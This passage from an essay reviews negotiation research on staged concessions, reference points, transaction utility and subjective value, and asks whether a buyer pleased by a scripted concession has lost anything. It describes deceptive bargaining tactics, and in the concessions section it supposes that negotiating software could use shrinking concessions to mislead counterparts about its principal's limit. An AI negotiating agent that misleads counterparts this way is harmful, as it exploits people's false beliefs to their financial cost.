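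Ward, Disston and colleagues (2008), in *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, came closer to isolating the effect of credit. They recruited 39 students who strongly supported legalising marijuana. Each discussed the subject for five minutes with an opponent of legalisation, another student who was secretly working for the researchers. The participant then rated ten proposals, most of which combined limited legalisation with something for its opponents, such as stiffer penalties for hard drugs. The experimenter secretly picked one that the participant had rated 4 out of 7, or "somewhat attractive", and the opponent offered it.

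The opponent told 19 participants that she had come with a different proposal but was changing it in light of what they had said. She told the other 20 that this was the proposal she had brought with her. Neither statement was true. Of those who believed they had prompted the change, 63 per cent accepted, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. The first group did not find the proposal more attractive than the second group did. They rated it a somewhat larger concession (4.05 against 3.45 on a seven-point scale), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

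The gap in acceptance is statistically significant only after an adjustment. Twelve of 19 people accepted in one group and 8 of 20 in the other, and a simple comparison of those numbers gives a p-value of about .15. Ward and colleagues report p = .0075 because they adjusted for how strongly each participant had supported legalisation beforehand, which differed between the groups by chance. The adjustment is reasonable, since stronger supporters would presumably be slower to compromise and more of them were in the group that got the credit. Still, with so few people, a handful of different decisions could have changed the conclusion.

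Felt influence was a poor explanation for the difference in acceptance. Participants who received credit felt more influential (4.26 against 3.25), but those who felt more influential were no more likely to accept the proposal. Participants who received credit also liked the opponent more, and a combined measure of liking and of how much she seemed to care about satisfying them accounted for part of the difference. This explanation is also uncertain, because participants gave those ratings after they had decided and may have liked her more because they had just agreed with her.

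For staged concessions, the more telling comparison may be between the opponent's two stories. When she said she had brought the proposal with her, openly presenting the compromise as planned, most people turned it down. The same compromise did better when it seemed to be a response. If that holds more widely, a staged concession depends on concealing the plan, and a negotiator can do that without giving up anything more by falsely crediting the counterpart's arguments. Ward and colleagues draw a different contrast with the 1972 experiment, which is that a show of moderation was not enough to persuade most people. But their opponent made only one offer and never came down from an earlier demand, so they did not test the kind of retreat that Benton's students saw.

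No one in the marijuana experiment got worse terms either. Each participant received a moderately appealing proposal, and the researchers had said that a polling firm would use only proposals that both sides agreed on. Judging by the participants' own ratings, those who accepted probably did better than those who refused.

### Concessions as information

A buyer can respond to a concession without feeling flattered or obliged. The buyer in course B, for example, might sensibly infer from shrinking concessions that the seller is close to the limit. A seller with plenty of room can keep cutting the price by the same amount, but has to make smaller cuts as that room runs out.

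Suppose the bicycle buyer thinks the seller's minimum is equally likely to be 600 or 800, which makes 700 on average. Suppose too that 80 per cent of sellers with the higher minimum make shrinking concessions, against 20 per cent of sellers with the lower one. Once the buyer has seen the concessions shrink, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

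P(800 | shrinking) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The buyer reasonably raises the estimate of the seller's minimum from 700 to 760. A seller with a minimum of 600 who shrinks the concessions on purpose benefits from the same inference. The tactic works because most sellers don't use it. If sellers with low minimums shrank their concessions as often as the others, the probability would stay at 0.5 and an alert buyer would ignore the pattern.

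*The impact of concession patterns on negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies of this with 2,311 people. Recipients of shrinking concessions made less ambitious counter-offers, and in a study that followed the bargaining through to a deal, they got worse terms. Another study supports the information explanation, because recipients of shrinking concessions thought the other side was closer to its limit than people who had seen other patterns did.

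INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds* describes an experiment in which MBA students negotiated with a simulated landlord over a flat advertised at 1,500 dollars a month. For some students, the landlord lowered the price in equal steps, to 1,400, 1,300 and then 1,200. For others, the steps shrank, and the price went to 1,300, 1,225 and then 1,200. Both groups ended up facing the same price, but the students who had seen equal steps replied with an average offer of 811 dollars, against 879 from those who had seen the steps shrink. Both offers were far below the landlord's price, so the 68-dollar difference doesn't measure how much extra rent anyone would have paid.

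In an experiment on a second-hand laptop priced at 1,500 dollars, the pattern of concessions also affected buyers' final offers. These averaged 909 dollars when the concessions were equal, 957 when they shrank slowly, and 975 when they shrank at a moderate rate. Offers averaged only 937 dollars when a very large first concession was followed by tiny ones, perhaps because this pattern made the original price look like a fluke.

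The largest difference arose over a signing bonus. Recruiters who raised their offer from 20,000 to 23,000 dollars in three shrinking steps received an average final counter-offer of 23,650 dollars, compared with 28,161 for recruiters who made the same increase in one step. This comparison changes both the number and the size of the concessions, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of shrinking them. A candidate who has seen one jump of 3,000 dollars might well expect another.

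People seldom use shrinking concessions unprompted. When the researchers asked 150 experienced professionals to plan a seller's offers over four rounds, 40 per cent cut the price by the same amount each time and only 6 per cent planned shrinking cuts. Some of the others thought shrinking cuts would not work, and some had never considered them. Negotiating software whose designers had read the research could use shrinking cuts in every negotiation, whatever its principal's real limit, and for some time its counterparts would keep interpreting the pattern as they do now.

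A staged limit did not have the same effect on recipients who had thought of a target before the negotiation, presumably because they relied less on the other side's behaviour to judge what was possible. In *What's the Best Way to Give Ground in a Negotiation?* (2021), an account for managers, Tey and colleagues advise against the tactic where market research makes the other side's limit easier to estimate. They also report that it works better when the negotiator adds a remark such as "I'm reaching my limit here." That remark is a lie if the negotiator still has plenty of room, whereas shrinking concessions alone mislead without stating anything false.

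These findings concern offers, beliefs and prices. They show that the pattern of concessions can cost the recipient money, which Benton's results could not show, but they do not show that the recipient leaves satisfied. A buyer who concludes that the seller has almost nothing left to give might be pleased, or might equally feel cornered because the seller seems to have stopped conceding.

### Suspicion and disappointment

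Offering a concession can also lower its value to the recipient, who may infer that anything an adversary is willing to give up was never worth much. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes the tendency to value a proposal less because the other side made it. In an early study of this tendency, Americans thought less of an arms-reduction proposal when they believed it came from the Soviet side. Other research by Ross and his colleagues found that people prefer a concession the other side is withholding to one it has offered.

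Reactive devaluation and the same-terms effect work in opposite directions, but they may apply to different things. The value of an arms treaty or a drug policy is hard to judge, and the other side's willingness to accept it is a clue. A reduction of 90 on a bicycle is worth 90 whoever offers it, but a seller who drops the price too readily could make the buyer less confident in the bicycle itself. In Kwon and Weingart's scenario study, the timing of concessions affected what people thought the object was worth.

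People may treat a negotiating opponent differently if they think it is a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players each faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI. Their opening offers averaged 3.333 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.386 to the AI-labelled one, and the overall gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds. The experiment measured what people gave, so it does not show whether they would value a concession less if it came from an AI. But it suggests that an AI agent could start from a worse position than a person using the same tactic.

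In Wong and Howard's experiment, people who recognised that a concession was staged went on to make tougher demands. Harvard's Program on Negotiation explains this as reciprocity in reverse, in which people who feel manipulated try to get even.

An extreme opening can damage relations even if nobody identifies it as a tactic. Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014), in *Winning a battle but losing the war*, had students negotiate in pairs over the sale of a pharmaceutical plant, and analysed the answers of 176 of them. They told about a third of the buyers to make the first offer, make it extreme, and disregard any offer the seller made first. They told another third only to do their best, and gave the rest no advice. The seller could get 17 million shekels elsewhere and the buyer could build a new plant for 25 million, which left a surplus of 8 million.

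The aggressive buyers paid 19.92 million on average, against about 21.55 million in the other two groups, so their sellers got about 37 per cent of the surplus instead of 57. These sellers were also less willing to deal with the same person again, averaging 3.56 on a five-point scale compared with about 4.2 in each of the other groups.

Large concessions did not seem to make these sellers happy with poor terms. When the aggressive buyers opened the bidding, their first offer averaged 15.63 million, less than the seller could get elsewhere, and the final prices imply that they typically came up by about 4 million. Buyers in the other groups who opened the bidding started much closer to the eventual price. In Maaravi and colleagues' analysis, sellers who got a lower price thought they had done worse than their classmates, were less satisfied, and were less willing to deal again. Once the analysis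 took account of the result, the aggressive tactic had no further effect on their attitudes, so there was no sign that sellers separately resented the way the buyer had bargained.

This result is the opposite of a reversal, and it is also evidence against insensitivity. It does not contradict Benton and colleagues outright, because Maaravi's team varied the opening offer and let the buyers concede as they liked. Unlike Benton's students, the sellers also had figures to compare the price with. Their instructions mentioned an old valuation of 19 million and the recent sale of a similar plant for 26 million, so a price of 20 million could look poor however far the buyer had moved to reach it.

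The wording of an offer may soften the disappointment. In four experiments with 1,522 people, including sales agents and MBA students, Schaerer and colleagues found that wording can change how extreme an offer seems, so a negotiator can claim more money without losing goodwill. The negotiator's power limited the effect.

Extreme openings also lead to fewer deals when people can turn to someone else. In a second experiment by Maaravi and colleagues, 52 MBA students spent twenty minutes buying and selling computer chips in a room of possible partners. Half had instructions to open aggressively. Those students failed to agree in 14 per cent of their negotiations, compared with 5 per cent for the others, and closed an average of 9.7 deals against 11.3. The aggressive buyers seem to have made more on each purchase, but the aggressive sellers made no more per sale than other sellers, possibly because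 sellers tend to name the first price anyway. Overall, the aggressive students earned about 10 per cent less than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

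## Experiments that change the comparison a negotiator makes

Most people who bargain lack the figures that Maaravi and colleagues gave their sellers, so they judge a deal by rougher standards, such as the price they hoped for, the worst price they would have taken, or what a friend paid. Psychologists call these standards reference points. An experimenter can change how people feel about a deal by changing the reference point without changing the terms. A negotiator can do the same, for example by making a concession, because the other side can then compare the final price with the abandoned demand.

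### When the other side says yes at once

In 2002, Galinsky, Seiden, Kim and Medvec published experiments on negotiations without concessions, using two imagined scenarios and a simulated negotiation. *Relief versus Regret* (Kray and Gelfand, 2009) describes one of the scenarios, in which a shopkeeper asks a customer to name a price for an Oriental rug. In one version the shopkeeper accepts immediately. In the other, the two exchange several offers before settling on the same price. The result was a same-terms effect, as people were significantly less satisfied when the shopkeeper accepted immediately.

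Counterfactual thinking, or imagining how events might have gone differently, explained the drop in satisfaction. An immediate yes is unusual, and it prompts the negotiator to think that a lower offer would have worked too. The number of such thoughts statistically accounted for the drop.

The effect did not require equal prices. Oesch and Galinsky point out in *First offers in negotiations* that people whose offers are accepted immediately tend to get better terms, since they never have to concede anything, but are less satisfied. The other side could make them more satisfied without an inflated opening demand, just by not agreeing too quickly.

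The buyer's disappointment is reasonable, because an immediate yes suggests that the offer was well above the shopkeeper's minimum. But the shopkeeper can hide this by hesitating before he accepts.

The more people thought about how they could have done better, the longer they spent preparing for their next negotiation. A customer left content by a staged haggle would have fewer of these thoughts and less reason to prepare. But people whose offers had been accepted immediately were also less willing to make the first offer next time, which may have been a mistake. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues pooled research up to March 2025 and found that negotiators who made the first offer did better by 0.42 standard deviations on average, although this advantage did not hold under every correction for unpublished results.

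Some people are relieved to avoid haggling. Kray and Gelfand asked 34 undergraduates to imagine negotiating a starting salary. Some read that they had asked for 50,000 dollars and the employer had agreed at once. Others read that they had asked for 54,000, the employer had offered 46,000, and they had settled on 50,000 after twenty minutes. Women reported more relief after the immediate agreement (5.33 against 4.00 on a seven-point scale). Men reported less relief after it, but the difference was not significant.

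In a later experiment, 118 MBA students imagined settling on a salary of 100,000 dollars, and the results mostly confirmed the original finding. Satisfaction averaged 3.14 after an immediate yes and 4.37 after concessions. Of the thoughts students listed, 59 per cent were about how they could have done better after an immediate yes, compared with 16 per cent after concessions. The satisfaction score combined contentment with the salary, confidence in having negotiated well and relief that the negotiation was over, so part of the gap reflects how students judged their own performance.

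In this experiment, women's reactions depended on whether they had read a note saying that employers use salary talks to judge a candidate's skills. Without the note, women were about as satisfied after an immediate yes (4.30) as after concessions (4.58), while men preferred concessions (3.08 and 4.86). Women who had read the note averaged 2.72 after an immediate yes. Kray and Gelfand's explanation is that women worry more about damaging the relationship when it is unclear whether hard bargaining is acceptable. In their separate survey, women rated the relationship with an employer as more important than doing well in the negotiation, while men rated the two about equally.

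The evidence that an immediate yes brings relief is weak. The MBA experiment had only 42 women, about ten in each version, and those who had not read the note were indifferent to an immediate yes. Still, some people may not enjoy seeing the other side make concessions, particularly in negotiations they find awkward.

### Targets and limits

A negotiator usually starts with both a target, the price they hope for, and a reservation price, the worst price they would accept. Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler (2002), in *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations*, compared people who focused on their target with people who focused on their reservation price. Those who focused on their target got better deals but were less satisfied with them. In the final experiment, reminding the target group of their reservation price after the negotiation made them more satisfied with the same deals.

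Oesch and Galinsky trace the reversal to the negotiator's own opening offer. Someone with a target opens more ambitiously, which moves the final price in their favour. But the opening offer then becomes a reference point, and each step away from it feels like a loss. The same mechanism could work against a staged concession. A bicycle seller who opens at 1,100 may provoke an extreme counteroffer, as the demanding opponent did in Benton and colleagues' experiment. The buyer may then regret moving so far from their own first offer.

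In these experiments the researchers directed the negotiators' attention, but a counterpart can also direct it with a single question. In one of Schaerer and colleagues' experiments, 306 people recruited online played the seller of a flat, with a minimum price of $320,000 and a target of $580,000. Everyone received an offer of $450,000. The buyer also asked some sellers how the offer compared with their minimum, and others how it compared with their target.

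| What the buyer asked about | Average counteroffer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Satisfaction with the offer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's minimum | 470,200 | 433,900 | 5.37 |
| Nothing | 506,778 | 466,515 | 4.91 |
| The seller's target | 522,717 | 484,899 | 4.16 |

When the buyer asked no question, the lowest price sellers would accept was, on average, above the 450,000 offered. When the buyer asked about their minimum, the average fell below 450,000, so that question alone may lead some sellers to accept an offer they would otherwise have refused.

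The offer was the same for everyone, so the higher satisfaction is a same-terms effect. As in the team's first experiment with a flat, nobody agreed a final price. If the two sides had met halfway, sellers asked about their minimum would have got about 460,000, compared with 478,000 for those asked nothing. The result would have been a reversal if the sellers who got less were still more satisfied.

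The question had similar effects on 201 professional salespeople. Those whose buyer asked about their fallback offer made lower counteroffers (483,155 pounds against 497,914) and were more satisfied (5.02 against 4.31) than those whose buyer asked about their target. Every salesperson heard one question or the other, so it is unclear how much the fallback question raised satisfaction and how much the target question lowered it.

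The tactic can backfire on a seller with a good alternative. Schaerer's team asked 603 people to play the owner of a restaurant chain who receives an offer of 7.5 million dollars. When the owner's other bid was only 4.5 million, the question about the minimum lowered the average counteroffer from 9.04 to 8.58 million and raised satisfaction from 5.05 to 5.45. When the other bid was 9.5 million, the question raised counteroffers from 9.82 to 10.34 million and lowered satisfaction from 2.04 to 1.54, as one would expect when a buyer draws attention to a better bid. The tactic therefore works on the people with the poorest alternatives, who also have the most to lose from a bad deal.

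Negotiators seldom think to ask the other side to compare an offer with its minimum. Only four of 304 MBA students did so in the negotiations the researchers examined. When Schaerer and colleagues let people choose between asking about the target and asking about the minimum, most preferred to ask about the target, often because they thought mentioning the minimum would be rude.

### Other people's prices

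Negotiators bring some reference points with them, such as targets and limits, and get others from learning how someone else did. Novemsky and Schweitzer varied the second kind in a scenario about buying an old coin. Buyers who had paid $80 rated their satisfaction at 5.68 out of 9 if they learned nothing more, 7.31 if they learned that a friend had paid $100 for a similar coin, and 4.41 if the friend had paid $60.

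Learning the seller's limit tended to lower buyers' satisfaction, even when it showed that they had done well. Buyers who learned that the seller would have gone no lower than 70 dollars had taken 30 dollars of a 40-dollar surplus. Their satisfaction averaged 4.73, compared with 5.68 for buyers who knew nothing about the limit, though the difference was not quite significant. They might have felt guilty about taking the larger share or regretted missing the other 10 dollars.

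Novemsky and Schweitzer tested these two explanations by giving 155 students versions of the story in which the seller gained different amounts. When students were told nothing about a friend, satisfaction averaged 6.04 if the seller had gained nothing, 5.36 if the seller had gained 10 dollars, and 2.77 if the seller had gained 30, the same as the buyer. Guilt would have produced the opposite order. These buyers wanted all of the available gain for themselves. A seller who wants satisfied customers therefore has good reason to appear to have nothing left to concede, whatever his profit on the sale.

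Information about other people's prices is unusually prominent in imagined purchases. In another experiment, students heard such information only after they had bargained in pairs for up to 40 minutes over a used truck. The experimenters pretended that they had forgotten the questionnaire and started the debriefing too early. They had one pair in each group announce its price, which was about 5,500 dollars in some groups and 4,500 in others, and then handed out the questionnaire. Buyers who had heard the higher price reported more satisfaction than buyers who had heard the lower one (12.9 against 11.8 on the sum of two 11-point scales), while sellers reported more satisfaction after hearing the lower price.

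This is a same-terms effect in a face-to-face negotiation, since everyone had settled before hearing the other price. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because both differences fall just short of statistical significance on a two-sided test. The researchers also assigned whole groups of about twenty pairs to hear one price or the other, so the 354 students made up only about nine groups, and something peculiar to one or two groups could have affected the result.

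In the other truck exercise, where the final price hardly predicted satisfaction, the best predictor was how well people thought they had done compared with others in the same role. This belief accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and 17 per cent in sellers'. Nobody had told them how the others had done, so they were guessing. Their guesses may have affected their satisfaction, but satisfied people may also have assumed that they had done well.

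An independent valuation reduces the influence of other people's prices. Novemsky and Schweitzer gave 202 airport passengers a version of the coin story with a professional appraiser. When the queue was too long for an appraisal, satisfaction averaged 5.94 if a friend had paid more and 3.31 if the friend had paid less. When the appraiser valued the coin at 120 dollars, the gap was smaller, with averages of 7.41 and 5.80. When he valued it at only 45 dollars, the friend's price made no significant difference to satisfaction. Accurate information about value protects people to some extent from being pleased with a bad price, but the bicycle buyer would not learn from a valuation how low the seller would go.

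### The value of feeling that one got a bargain

The economist Richard Thaler put the idea of a reference point into a formula. Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, quotes a film reviewer whose sister paid 185 dollars a month towards a shared flat with a total rent of 235. The room was worth 185 to her, but she was unhappy because her flatmate paid only 50. To explain such cases, Thaler distinguished acquisition utility, which depends on what a purchase is worth compared with its price, from transaction utility, which depends on how the price compares with a reference price. In the simplest version,

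satisfaction = (value − price) + k(reference price − price),

where k is the weight a buyer gives to having got a bargain. Standard economic theory assumes that k is zero. Thaler remarked that "pathological bargain hunters" would have a weight above 1.

The formula shows when the bicycle buyer would prefer the worse deal. The bicycle is worth 1,000 to the buyer, and suppose that the seller's opening price serves as the reference price. Then satisfaction is:

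- Course A (firm at 760): (1,000 − 760) + k(760 − 760) = 240
- Course B (1,100 down to 820): (1,000 − 820) + k(1,100 − 820) = 180 + 280k
- Course C (1,100 down to 760): (1,000 − 760) + k(1,100 − 760) = 240 + 340k

The buyer is happier in course B than in course A, which is a reversal, if 280k is more than 60, so k must exceed about 0.21. If k is close to 0.21, the two courses score almost the same, which would look like insensitivity. If k is 0.1, the buyer enjoys the concession but not enough to make up for the higher price, and course B scores 208 against 240 for course A. Any positive k produces a same-terms effect, because course C then scores higher than course A. The same psychological tendency can therefore produce all three results, depending on how strong it is and how much more the buyer pays in course B.

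In *Transaction Utility and Consumer Choice*, Huang (2018) estimated this weight with real money. Participants bought virtual products that the experimenter had given a cash value, and they kept the difference between that value and the price. Real products would have made the weight harder to estimate, because a high original price can make people think a product is better. Similarly, if an asking price of 1,100 persuaded the buyer that the bicycle was worth 60 more than they had thought, course B would seem as good as course A even if k were zero.

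In one game, participants had a five-dollar coupon and chose between a product that earned them more and one that let them use more of the coupon. They chose the second product 30 per cent of the time. Huang estimated from these choices that participants would give up 37 to 57 cents to gain a dollar of perceived discount, which is a k of 0.37 to 0.57. At a k of 0.37, the bicycle buyer's satisfaction would be about 284 in course B, compared with 240 in course A.

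In another game, 358 students were more likely to buy when an irrelevant original price was higher than the selling price. Displaying their potential earnings on the screen did not change this, which showed that the effect does not depend on people failing to calculate those earnings.

These participants lost real money, unlike people who imagine buying a rug or a coin, so their choices are good evidence that some people will pay for the feeling of a discount. But the sums were small, and participants in the coupon game took the higher earnings 70 per cent of the time, so an average weight above 0.21 does not mean that every buyer would prefer course B. Huang also measured what people chose, not how satisfied they were afterwards, and nobody in the experiment haggled. The rules of the game set the price that participants used for comparison, whereas a seller would have an interest in making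 that price look high.

### When the opening price does not work as a reference

A buyer may not believe the opening price. Thaler defines the reference price as an expected or "just" price that depends mainly on fairness, which in turn depends largely on what the item cost the seller. A seller can't set that price by announcing a number. Suppose a sceptical buyer ends up with a reference price of 930, halfway between 760 and 1,100. Satisfaction in course B is then 180 + 110k, and the buyer prefers it only if k exceeds 0.55, which is near the top of Huang's range. If the buyer is sure that 800 is the fair price whatever the seller asks, satisfaction is 240 + 40k in course A and 180 − 20k in course B, so the buyer never prefers the worse deal.

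The straight-line formula probably also overstates the pleasure of a large discount. In Thaler's full theory, each additional unit of gain matters less than the one before, so the difference between 10 and 20 dollars seems greater than the difference between 110 and 120. Huang's estimates come from discounts of a few dollars, so the weight they give may be too high for a discount of 280.

A high opening price can also offend the other side. Petrowsky and colleagues combined 41 comparisons and found that ambitious first offers lowered the recipient's subjective value by 0.40 standard deviations on average, with little sign of publication bias. In one of their own experiments, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant who could pay at most 25 million dollars, and the seller opened at 21, 26, 31 or 36 million. Higher openings made buyers think worse of the relationship, and the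 data best supported anger as the explanation. Maaravi's sellers showed no such resentment once the analysis controlled for the price they got. However, they answered after the deal, while Petrowsky's buyers answered right after the opening offer.

The formula can include anger as a deduction. If the opening price of 1,100 annoys the buyer as much as losing 40 would, the concession has to make up for 100 instead of 60, and the threshold for k rises from 0.21 to 0.36, just below Huang's lowest estimate. A somewhat angrier buyer would prefer the firm seller. However, Petrowsky's buyers gave their ratings before the seller could make a concession, and the script never allowed one. Buyers might forgive a high opening price once the seller lowers it, or they might stay annoyed.

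## Questionnaire evidence on what satisfaction is worth

Thaler's formula adds the pleasure of a bargain to the gain from a purchase, as though both could be measured in the same units. If they can, the buyer who pays 820 and enjoys seeing the price come down has received something for the extra 60, and staged concessions are much less of a concern. Whether they can depends on what negotiators' satisfaction consists of, how closely it follows the terms, and whether it benefits them later.

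Curhan and colleagues designed the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire to measure this satisfaction, because researchers had no agreed way to measure it and mostly did not try. A review they cite found that only 16 per cent of negotiation studies from 1993 to 2002 measured perceptions or attitudes.

### Building the inventory

The team began by asking 103 people what they cared about in negotiations. The group included students, members of the public in Boston, and negotiators for unions or management. Each person recalled one business and one personal negotiation, listed everything that had mattered, and rated the importance of each item from 1 to 7. The answers fell into 20 categories, including money, saving face, and religious duty.

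Participants listed the terms of the deal more often than anything else, but half did not list them. In business negotiations, people who listed both terms and other items gave the terms an average importance of 5.38 and the other items 5.31. This is weak evidence that feelings matter as much as terms, because people rated only the items they had listed as important, so most were bound to score fairly high.

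Fifteen members of Harvard's Program on Negotiation then sorted 40 cards, two for each category, into piles of similar items. A statistical analysis of the piles produced the four groups of feelings that make up subjective value. Curhan's team wrote more than sixty questions about these feelings and used the answers of 141 business students to choose the best four for each group. In a new sample of 272 students, a model with the four groups fitted the answers better than a single scale did, although the groups overlap a good deal.

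To see how the scores relate to results, the team had 104 business students at MIT negotiate in pairs over the sale of recycling equipment. Each side earned points for the terms it obtained.

| Part of the inventory | Sample question | Correlation with points |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Did you feel like you forfeited or "lost" in this negotiation? (reverse-scored) | .25 |
| Self | Did this negotiation make you feel more or less competent as a negotiator? | −.06 |
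| Process | Did your counterpart consider your wishes, opinions, or needs? | .16 |
| Relationship | Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart? | .05 |
| All 16 questions | | .12 |

Only the correlation between points and feelings about the outcome is statistically significant. A correlation of .25 means that points accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in those feelings, the same figure that Novemsky and Schweitzer found for sellers of the used truck. Points accounted for under 2 per cent of the variation in total inventory scores. But with about a hundred students, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation with the total score runs from roughly −.07 to .31, so the data don't establish that satisfaction is insensitive to points.

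The correlation could also be low for innocent reasons. Twelve of the 16 questions are not about the terms. On some issues in the exercise both sides could gain, so a student with few points had not necessarily lost them to the other side. *Parallel and Divergent Predictors of Objective and Subjective Value in Negotiation* adds that some influences improve both results and feelings, while others improve one and worsen the other. An overall correlation near zero could result from a mixture of the two.

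The inventory records the impression a negotiation has left. The bicycle seller who comes down from 1,100 appears to have considered the buyer's wishes, and a buyer who gives a high score on that question is answering sincerely, even if the seller planned every concession. How people negotiate can apparently raise such scores without any change in the terms. In *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical*, participants read reconstructed chats, imagined being one of the negotiators, and answered 13 questions of this kind. Nothing indicated the other person's gender, so the preference in the title must come from something in the conversations.

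### Later choices, jobs and deals

Weeks after the recycling exercise, the MIT students rated their former counterparts as possible teammates for a contest that counted towards their grade. Students whose inventory score was one standard deviation higher gave ratings 0.42 standard deviations higher. The points they had earned made no detectable difference (0.05). When the team asked about professional contact after the course, the figures were 0.55 for the inventory and −0.18 for points. The result for points was only marginally significant, but it suggests that students who had won more were, if anything, less keen to stay in touch.

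*The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences* argues that negotiators should care how both sides feel, because those feelings have objective consequences. This is good advice for the bicycle seller, who benefits from the buyer's satisfaction because a buyer who paid too much but felt well treated may come back. Two follow-up studies more directly address the separate question of whether that satisfaction is worth anything to the buyer.

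In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) surveyed people about their job offer negotiations and, a year later, about their jobs. Those who reported higher subjective value from the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and less inclined to leave. The economic outcomes they negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these attitudes, including satisfaction with pay.

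A good experience of negotiating may make people happier at work, but the link could have other causes. An employer that treats candidates considerately probably treats its staff the same way, and this alone could produce the link. Mood could also contribute. 80,000 Hours' *Job satisfaction research* points out that people in a good mood may rate both their satisfaction and the features of their job more highly. It adds that what looks like an effect in this field may be the cause. Attitudes measured a year later can't have caused the earlier feelings, but a candidate who already loved the job may have enjoyed the negotiation for that reason.

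A generally cheerful personality is a less likely explanation. In the recycling exercise, inventory scores did not correlate significantly with any of six personality traits. Still, those students had randomly assigned partners, whereas candidates and employers choose each other.

The lack of an effect of pay is just as hard to interpret. Jobs with long hours or dull work may pay more to compensate, which would hide a real benefit of higher pay. People also adapt to their pay. Konrad, Yang and colleagues, in *Preferences for job attributes associated with work and family*, followed 171 MBA students and found that how much they valued a high salary at the start predicted how satisfied they were with their salary three years later, but not how much they earned. They suggest that people adjust their feelings when they can't get what they wanted. People who remain content with poor pay may therefore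 be partly resigned to it.

In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate in two rounds. Those who felt better after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart, even after controlling for first-round results. First-round feelings also predicted who wanted to negotiate with the same person again, but first-round results did not.

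The 2006 paper offers a plausible explanation, which is that rapport leads people to share information and so find terms that suit both. This can happen only if they have more than price to negotiate. In a second bicycle sale, anything the buyer saved would be the seller's loss, so goodwill could benefit both only by preventing an impasse. People who are easy to deal with might also enjoy the first round and do well in the second, whether or not their feelings about the first affected the later result.

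Neither follow-up study randomly assigned people to feel satisfied or dissatisfied, so neither can show that the feelings caused the later results. To test that, an experimenter would have to raise satisfaction while holding the terms fixed, perhaps with a scripted concession like the one in course C, and then follow everyone into later dealings. *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* (Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues, 2015) found that earlier profitable or unprofitable dealings changed people's feelings, motives and opening positions in a later negotiation. But feelings in that study followed profit, so it provides little evidence about people who did badly and felt good.

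The MIT News article *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction* describes research by William Becker and Jared Curhan on undergraduates and on employees of a shipping company who repeatedly negotiated fuel prices. People who felt proud after one negotiation did worse in the next if it was with somebody new. At the shipping company, the effect was gone by the following day. Curhan attributes the worse results to people letting their guard down when they credit a success to their own skill.

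A staged concession seems well suited to producing this sort of pride. The students in Benton and colleagues' study felt responsible for their opponent's concessions, even though these were scripted. A buyer who believes they talked the seller down from 1,100 might then overpay for a helmet at another shop.

### Has a pleased counterpart lost anything?

Someone could defend the seller in course B by arguing that the buyer lost nothing that matters. On this view, nobody forced the buyer to pay 820, the buyer's enjoyment of the deal is a benefit like any other, and the satisfaction will last.

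Few people would deny that enjoyment is a benefit. Curhan and colleagues illustrate the worth of such feelings with O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi*, in which a husband and wife each sell their most prized possession to buy the other a present, and each sale makes the other's present useless. They end up poorer, but it would be odd to say they have only lost. Their devotion is real and they both know what happened, whereas the bicycle seller planned the apparent sacrifice and the buyer does not know it.

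In the survey behind the inventory, people listed positive emotion among the things that mattered to them, but they also listed fairness, trust and being listened to, which depend on how the other side actually behaves. A staged concession can make people feel fairly treated when they have not been, which is a poor substitute for those who wanted fair treatment itself.

It also doesn't follow that the enjoyment is worth 60. In business, the person who feels it often isn't the one who pays. If the buyer in course B is a purchasing manager, the manager gets the satisfaction and the employer pays the extra 60. For many of the supplier contracts that AI agents now negotiate, the defence would work only if the manager's satisfaction were worth something to the firm.

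The job study gives some support to the claim that satisfaction lasts. But employees meet their employer every day, which can renew their original impression in a way that a second-hand bicycle sale does not. Candidates also rarely find out how much more an employer would have paid, so the study probably shows how long satisfaction lasts while that information stays hidden. Some feelings about a deal pass quickly. The pride of Becker and Curhan's shipping employees had no effect by the next day.

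The buyer's free acceptance of 820 is not enough to support the defence. It shows that the buyer preferred 820 to no deal, but not that the buyer preferred it to 760, which the seller could have accepted but never offered. Vanderbilt University's *On the Wrong Foot* discusses a similar case, the "exploding" job offer, which expires quickly. Many candidates accept such offers because the job is good or they have no good alternative, and the way a company treats people in the negotiation can still have an effect months or years later.

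The seller's defender could reasonably answer an accusation of foul play by saying that anyone who haggles knows that opening prices are inflated and that sellers hide their limits. This does not show that the buyer lost nothing, because people who willingly take a risk, such as gamblers, still lose when it goes against them.

The most serious reply to the defence is that the buyer's satisfaction in course B rests on the belief that 820 captured 90 per cent of the surplus, and it might disappear if the buyer learned the seller's real minimum. People's contentment does seem to depend on what they believe others get. *The Relative Utility Hypothesis With and Without Self-reported Reference Wages*, by de la Garza, Mastrobuoni and colleagues, used surveys of 90,000 union employees at 62 Japanese companies and found that those who thought their peers earned more were less satisfied with their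 jobs and their lives. The causation could run the other way, since discontented workers may imagine that everyone else is better paid. The finding also concerns beliefs about colleagues' pay, not about the most an employer would have paid.

### Two views of the buyer's welfare

Whether a pleasant false belief can make up for lost money depends partly on what it means for someone's life to go well. On one view, a person's welfare is how they feel. The classic version of this view is hedonism. On another view, welfare is getting what they would want if they knew the relevant facts.

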